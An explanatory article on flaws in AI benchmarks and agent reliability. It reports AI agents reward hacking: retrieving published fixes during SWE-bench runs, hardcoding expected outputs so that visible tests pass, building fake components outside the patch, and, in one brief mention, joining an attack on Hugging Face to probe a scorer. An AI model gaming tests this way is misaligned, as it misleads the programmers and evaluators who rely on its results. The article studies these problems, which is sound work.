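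Some unit tests were too strict, some requirements were missing and some instructions were misleading, despite the added lists. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the most common problem in 9.4% of all the public tasks, while the agents' review put the share at 4.1%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

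The same flaws affect training data made in this way. *SWE-Gym* is a collection of tasks for training coding agents, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 of them by two AI systems. A system could call a test too strict only if it wrote a different fix and showed that the test rejected it. The systems found such a fix and judged it reasonable for 1,091 tasks, though they disagreed on 128 of these. A model that trains on such tasks is rewarded for matching the original programmer's choices as well as for solving the problem.

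In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agents' review found 200 broken tasks. If nobody could honestly pass them, the highest honest score would be 72.6%, but models had reached 80.3%. Weak unit tests account for some of the difference, and agents were also finding the original fixes. An agent can also sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the style of the surrounding code.

### Looking up the fix during the test

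Every public SWE-bench task has an answer published on GitHub, and an agent with internet access can search for it. If the evaluator has left the project's later history in the sandbox, the agent may find the answer there without using the internet. Unlike contamination, retrieval during a test doesn't require the model to have seen the fix in training, so filtering the training data can't prevent it.

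In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain uses "reward hacking" to mean raising a benchmark score by a route that the benchmark's designers did not intend. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, measured how often this happened when Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. A second AI model read the record of each attempt, without knowing whether it had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved a known fix. It judged that the agent had done so in 63% of the successful attempts. Across all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% and in the project's stored history in 9%.

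Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access limited to approved sources of software packages. The score for Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

The drop is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. By a rough calculation, Opus 4.8 both retrieved a fix and passed on 55% of all tasks, yet it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve fixes. It could therefore pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up, though it may have remembered some of the answers from training.

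Scale AI later found a similar pattern. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues report that a leading model copied the original fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the 731 tasks, close to the 14 points Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's test.

Retrieval can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under the usual conditions but by only 6.0 points under Cursor's stricter ones. OpenAI's GPT models lost between one and four points on this benchmark under the stricter conditions, so stronger models do not all rely on retrieval to the same degree.

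Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a competing model, and Jain uses the findings to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain acknowledges that the amount of retrieval depends on the prompt, and that agents tried it more often when told to keep working without stopping. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so some of the lost points may not have come from copied answers.

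A programmer would be sensible to use an existing fix, so whether an agent is cheating when it does the same depends on the rules of the test, which have often been unclear. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, discovered in 2025 that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from records the others had published.

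CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. It also advises evaluators to state their rules in the prompt and enforce them. If some models exploit a vague rule more than others, the scores partly measure that tendency. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI also blocks network access during its runs and deletes all project history dated after the issue.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. The replacement benchmark contained different tasks, so copying may not explain the whole change.

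The people who enter an agent can also supply it with answers. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, found that one entrant had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another company's agent uploaded the unit tests for each task as it started, which the company called an accident. The maintainers removed both entries from the leaderboard. A third agent had fetched solutions from the internet and added them to its own instructions, so the maintainers gave those attempts a score of zero. They now require a full record of every successful attempt and use an AI judge to look for retrieved answers.

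Agents may also try to find out how the scorer works. Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents most often gave this reason for joining an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026.

### Repairing the tasks

Scale AI, working with Reflection AI, released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to find suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them. They kept a change to a task's instructions only if another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, could work from the new text and write code that passed the hidden tests.

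They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. The table groups the flaws by their usual effect on a score.

| Flaw | Usual effect on the score | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | Lowers it | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | Lowers it | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the unit tests | Lowers it | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions reveal part of the solution | Raises it | 18 | 4 |
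| Unit tests too weak | Raises it | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is about two-thirds of the benchmark, but it isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 30%, because many of the grading repairs only stopped the harness from running unrelated tests that could crash or run out of time. Without the first and last rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark, although some needed only a short addition to the instructions.

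One repaired task shows how a missing requirement can hide agents' ability. Agents had to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program could not read an application's name, it had to use "Sample" to pass the unit test, but the instructions led agents to use "Sample.app". No system had solved the task in the earlier runs. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they compared solved it.

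Agents now work without internet access, and their patches are graded in a fresh copy of the environment. The fresh copy matters because some agents that could not download a software component built a fake one outside the patch. These attempts passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed in the fresh copy.

Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%, so the repaired benchmark is close to saturation. Dan and colleagues say that small differences at the top no longer indicate a difference in ability, and they offer a set of 51 harder tasks on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Even with the internet blocked, a model may still know some of the original fixes from training, because the fixes are older than the models.

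Repairs to Terminal-Bench had a similar effect on scores but hardly changed the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found flaws in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the order of 19 agents before and after the repairs was 0.958. The broken tasks had apparently lowered most agents' scores to a similar extent.

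Retrieval damages comparisons more because it helps some models much more than others. Looking up answers added less than one point to Opus 4.6's score and more than 20 to Composer 2.5's, so benchmark-specific gains varied more between models.

### Passing the visible tests without finishing the program

Outside benchmarks, programmers often give an agent a set of unit tests and let it work until they all pass. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI studied how much programmers can infer about the finished program from such a result. They wrote 30 tasks that each require a complete program, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification, visible unit tests that the agent can run any number of times, and hidden ones that it never sees.

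The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test asks for all three in one query. The specification already demands that the features work together, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

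Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on the method it used to improve its drafts. Among the worst results, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

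In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a computer can run. Instead, it wrote a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs and returned them whenever it recognised one. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft in the same run was a real compiler and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between drafts used only the visible score, so it kept the program with the stored outputs.

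Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an unfinished program would also have a gap without any attempt to game the tests. Suppose each of three features works 90% of the time, and their failures are independent. The program then passes about 90% of tests that use one feature and 73% of tests that use all three, a gap of 17 points. The gap matters either way to anyone who has to rely on the program, because the visible tests overstate how much of it works.

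Showing the agents more of the requirements did not reliably help. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the code.

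## How prompts, software and sample size change a score

Two careful teams can run the same model on the same questions and publish different scores. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch suspected that different settings caused the gap but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

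Published scores for the same model still differ. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the benchmark tables that AI companies published with their new models in September 2026. On AutomationBench, a benchmark for agents, Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic reported the higher score, 75.4% against Meta's 68.3%. Marie attributes such gaps to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring.

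### The choices in a harness

Even for a multiple-choice test, the evaluator has to choose the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples, the option labels, the temperature and a rule for finding the answer in the reply. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, and no two of them use the same prompt and temperature. Their default temperatures range from 0 to 1, and two of the four prompts tell the model to think step by step.

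Testing agents involves further choices, such as which tools to provide, how much of the conversation to keep, and when to stop. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Extra resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly affected the score up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, the agent could solve some tasks using methods that tighter limits had made impossible. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. With little memory, the installation fails before they have written any code, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

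The company that hosts a model can affect the score too. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that some cut replies short or rejected requests at busy times. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels of that setting.

### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues changed only the character between the sample questions in the prompt. They tried 30 options, including commas, hash signs and line breaks. The table shows each model's accuracy on MMLU in per cent.

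| Model | Worst character | Average | Best character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 39.8 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8 | 43.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2 | 73.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 69.3 | 78.6 |

The larger Llama model was nearly as sensitive as the small one. Su and colleagues could make any model in their ranking come first by changing only the character.

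The gap between the best and worst of 30 characters exaggerates the usual risk, though. For the four open models, the standard deviation across characters was about 4 to 6 points. By a rough calculation, the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance in GPT-4o's scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open models' scores varied by only 2 to 10 points. A line break, which many evaluators would choose anyway, was among the best separators. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's average on MMLU by 14 points and the two Llama models' averages by about 3.

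### Twenty-six ways to run the same questions

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested only settings that an evaluator could reasonably defend. Twelve open models each answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks under 26 settings. Twenty-four settings combined six orders of the options with four prompt formats, and the harness read the answer from the model's reply. The other two used likelihood scoring, the default in widely used evaluation software, which selects the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability.

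One model, Gemma 4 31B, scored from 31% to 89%. On average, changing the scoring method affected the most answers, followed by changing the prompt format and then the order of the options. Evaluators often keep the option order fixed but don't document the scoring method.

Four of the 12 models came first under at least one setting. Gemma 4 31B won 16 times and Qwen3-14B won eight times, usually by wide margins. The other two models each won once, by one question and three questions, so their wins mean little. Both wins came under likelihood scoring, which some evaluators consider unsuitable for chat models. Without likelihood scoring, first place still depended on the prompt. Gemma won whenever the options were labelled with plain letters and Qwen won whenever they were labelled with digits, even when the question wording and option order were the same.

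Parupudi also compared adjacent models in the ranking, using only the questions on which neither model's result ever changed. On these questions, every pair was tied or differed by a single answer. On average, 95.7% of the gap between neighbours came from questions where the setting mattered. This evidence is limited because only 72 to 336 questions per pair remained. Similar models would also tend to agree on these questions, since one that a model gets right under all 26 settings is probably very easy for it, and one it always gets wrong is probably very hard. Parupudi does not claim that the neighbours are equally capable.

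The study covers multiple-choice questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Newer models that reason at length before answering may be less sensitive to wording. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one such model, gpt-oss, on GPQA Diamond. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions.

### Settings that favour one model

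A developer can use this sensitivity to make its model look better without publishing a false number. Suppose the company behind Llama 3.1 8B ran the model with its best separator and compared the result with Qwen2.5 7B's average score. By the figures in the table, Llama would lead 52.0% to 49.7%. If each model used its best separator, Qwen would lead by 13 points.

Marie describes a similar imbalance in launch announcements. A company may search for a good configuration and test its new model with the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, but take its competitors' scores from older or less favourable tests. Google and Meta disclose that many of the rival scores in their tables come from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. Reusing a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, but readers often can't tell whether they do.

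GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, show how much the harness can affect a score. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The best score was 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the 99.9% score.

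The higher score is useful to a customer whose software also preserves the reasoning, but it would be misleading next to a competitor's score from the standard harness. Epoch AI recommends using a shared harness to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out the most a model can do. A developer that tries many settings and publishes the best result also benefits from luck, as it would if it tested many versions of the model.

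### Harness effects and repeated runs

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a gap between two harnesses may be partly due to chance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. To judge how much of such a gap comes from the harness, one needs to know how much the score varies across repeated runs with the same setup.

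In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of results changed, whether they switched harnesses or reran the same one. They also compared each pair of harnesses on four models, using a larger set of about 445 tasks. In eight of these 12 comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence.

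A harness can change one model's score a great deal even if it makes little difference on average. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with the OpenCode harness than with the other two, apparently because OpenCode didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with the simplest harness.

The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed results statistically across many benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of harness effects. Both studies used working agent products, whose differences may be smaller than those between a harness that keeps a model's reasoning and one that discards it.

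### The standard error of a score

Even with identical settings, a score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a score of 80% on 500 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

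If two models score around 80% on separate samples of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of their difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so the difference must be about 5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. MGSM, for example, contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. A model that gets a problem wrong in French will often get it wrong in German too, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would. Miller found that allowing for these groups nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

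### Comparing models on the same questions

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because neither can benefit from an easier sample. If ρ is the correlation between their results on individual questions, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

If two scores each have a standard error of 1.8 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is also 1.8 points, so a difference of about 3.5 points is enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

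In an invented example, model A answers 418 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 400, a lead of 3.6 percentage points. Both models get 369 right and both get 51 wrong, so these 420 questions don't help to decide which model is better. Of the other 80, A alone solves 49 and B alone solves 31. The paired standard error is 1.8 points, so A's lead is just statistically significant. An analyst who saw only the two totals would calculate a standard error of 2.4 points and would not find the lead significant.

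Wang (2025) checked this on more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was roughly equal to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, as it is in this example. Readers can therefore use the ordinary standard error as a quick test of a difference, even when a company publishes only the total scores.

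Some of the remaining uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and can be reduced by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, two models that solve about half of them must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant if their results are treated as separate samples. Wang puts the threshold at 8 points for a paired comparison, and at 2 to 4 points if the paired results are also averaged.

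Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging over repeated answers. At zero, a model may always get right a true-or-false question that it previously got right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it previously got right 40% of the time. Its answers to each question no longer vary, but its scores differ more from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, the variance due to the choice of questions triples, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

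Many published rankings don't meet these standards. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard error also doesn't account for differences in settings. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the evaluator has documented and matched the setups.

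### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

How much uncertainty to report depends on whether the score is meant to measure benchmark accuracy (on these questions only) or generalised accuracy (on similar questions too). Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 400 of 500 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but the estimate of its generalised accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

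Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who draw this distinction in NIST AI 800-3, point out that evaluators often use one formula for both purposes. The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Such a result shows which model did better on the test, but not which would do better on new questions of the same kind.

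The report also recommends a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields. A simple version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. This is the kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, applied to single questions. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 has about an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimates them from all the AI models' results together. Keller and colleagues applied their version to 22 AI models on three benchmarks, and it gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did.

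The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions on GPQA Diamond were particularly hard for the AI models, and that the difficulty labels supplied by the question writers were only weakly related to how the models did. The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions, one involving simple tables and the other logical arguments, on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question than results on the logical arguments, but were more consistent on any given question.

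The narrower intervals rely on extra assumptions, for example about how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators can check some of these, but if the assumptions are wrong, the results may look more precise than they are. The method also can't correct for an unrepresentative benchmark, because generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test.

### Measuring saturation

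As the best models' scores on a benchmark get closer together, the uncertainty in those scores can become larger than the gaps between them. Akhtar and colleagues call such a benchmark saturated only if the scores are also near the highest level that seems possible on it, and stagnated if they are well below that level.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

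R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap divided by an estimate of its standard error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the standard error, and near 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks reached that level.

In an ordinary standard error, m would be the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using n would make the largest nearly always look unsaturated. But this treats a benchmark of 500 questions as if it had about 22, which raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to 8.5. That nearly fivefold increase is larger than the threefold one Miller found for related questions.

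Suppose the best model scores 83% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 77%, a significant difference by the usual test. The study's method, which uses √n in place of n, gives an R of 0.50 and an index of 0.78, so it would classify the benchmark as highly saturated, or barely able to separate these models. Using n gives an R of 2.4 and an index of 0.003, which is in the lowest of the study's five categories.

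When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with the full number of questions, n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. Using n can only lower the index, so the count would be 29 or fewer.

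The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, even if much higher scores are possible. Five models tied at 30% would therefore produce a high index, just as five tied at 95% would. Some of the 29 may have only stagnated, and better models could again get clearly different scores on them.

### A test that models mastered

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated through real progress. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026).

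The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found errors in 40% of the original Tier 4 problems and later released a corrected version. Rescaling the early score to allow for the faulty problems raises it only to about 8%. Sampling error can't explain the rise either, since even on a test of 50 questions the standard error is at most about 7 points.

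The strongest evidence that the improvement is real comes from outside the benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The training data could not have contained the solutions, because nobody had found them. Wang remarks that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem.

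## What average accuracy leaves out about reliability

Suppose a benchmark has no leaked answers or broken tasks, and enough tasks to make sampling error negligible. Two customer-service agents both score 90% on it. The patchy agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt, so it may grant a refund request on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday.

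### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures based on repeated attempts tell these agents apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and an evaluator averages the results over all the tasks.

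| Measure | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |
| pass^20 | 12% | 90% |

Pass^k has to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. Raising the overall score of 90% to the fifth power gives 59% for both agents, which is right for the erratic agent but badly wrong for the patchy one. A published accuracy figure is therefore not enough to calculate pass^k. Evaluators have to run each task several times and keep the result of each run.

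A programmer with good unit tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that works, so pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, describes what the programmer will get. When an agent issues refunds, every attempt takes effect, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is the better guide. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers.

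In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), evaluators repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46% across models, so instability depends on the agent as well as the task. On the second run, scores tended to fall on tasks that had originally passed and rise on tasks that had failed. The paper points out that the average hid this effect completely, because the changes cancelled out and no model's average rose by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

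### Four dimensions borrowed from engineering

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge whether a system is dependable. They found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

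Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. Its main measure, outcome consistency, is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the patchy agent scores 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because the formula measures sameness and ignores success. Rabanser and colleagues average outcome consistency with two other measures, one for whether the agent takes similar steps each time and one for whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money.

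With only a few runs, this formula overstates the consistency of an unsteady agent. The erratic agent would succeed in all five runs on 59% of tasks, and those tasks would look perfectly consistent. Its measured score would average about 0.71. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, describes the formula as a summary of the observed runs, not an estimate of future ones. The tracker also records a correction to an earlier formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three in five. The corrected scores are 0.36 and 0.04.

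Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions get worse:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before the change, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9. They calculate separate scores for rewording, faults in the agent's tools, and harmless changes of format, such as a flight database switching from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. Because the formula compares two averages, an agent would still score 1 if, after rewording, it failed some tasks it had previously solved but solved the same number it had previously failed.

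Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success, so that among tasks on which an agent claims 80% confidence, it should succeed on about 80%. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The study's overall predictability measure, based on the Brier score, combines the two:

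P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always states 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it got wrong. Its P, which is one minus the Brier score, is 0.79. The second states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. It is less well calibrated, but its P is 0.97, and a company could catch all its failures by sending every low-confidence case to a person.

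Safety here has the narrow meaning of limited damage during ordinary work. An AI judge reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation. Harm severity starts from 1 and subtracts the average seriousness of the violations that did occur, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. The two combine as

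S = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, predictability and robustness into one overall score but leave safety out. An agent that behaves well in 99% of runs and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99, and averaging that with the other dimensions would hide the danger further. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition an agent must meet, whatever its other scores.

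### Fifteen models over two years

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA tasks require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. An agent passes a τ-bench task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state, for example with the right flight changed.

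The researchers ran each task five times and tested five reworded versions of the instructions, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed data formats and injected faults into a fifth of tool calls. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Answers can still vary at that setting because small rounding differences arise when a server batches requests differently.

The original τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the researchers excluded 24 because an earlier audit had found mistakes in them. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details or required cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

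Such mistakes distort predictability in particular. An agent looks overconfident if it solves a task, says it is certain and is then marked wrong. When the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent, while consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the team asked NIST to warn evaluators about this effect.

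Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table compares three models on the 26 airline tasks, using Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
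|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Calibration and compliance improved most clearly across the 15 models. Newer models break the rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Outcome consistency hardly changed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

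Models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but a user who wants to know which answers to check needs a model that can pick out its own wrong answers. This ability, called discrimination, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent solves 79.2% of tasks but scores only 0.57 on discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. An agent that solves 33.2% of tasks scores 0.80.

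Rewording caused more trouble than technical faults. On GAIA, the agents' robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1, while 14 of the 15 scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. But the fault test was less demanding than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, before the agent sees an error. An agent would therefore see an unresolved fault on only about 2% of calls.

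*Claw-Eval* (2026) caused up to 60% of calls to fail or stall and ran each task three times. For all three models in the main experiment, pass@3, the share of tasks completed at least once, stayed nearly flat as faults became more common, while pass^3, the share completed all three times, fell sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, which coped best, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. An evaluator who looked only at pass@3 would have concluded that the faults did little harm.

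### How far to trust the finding

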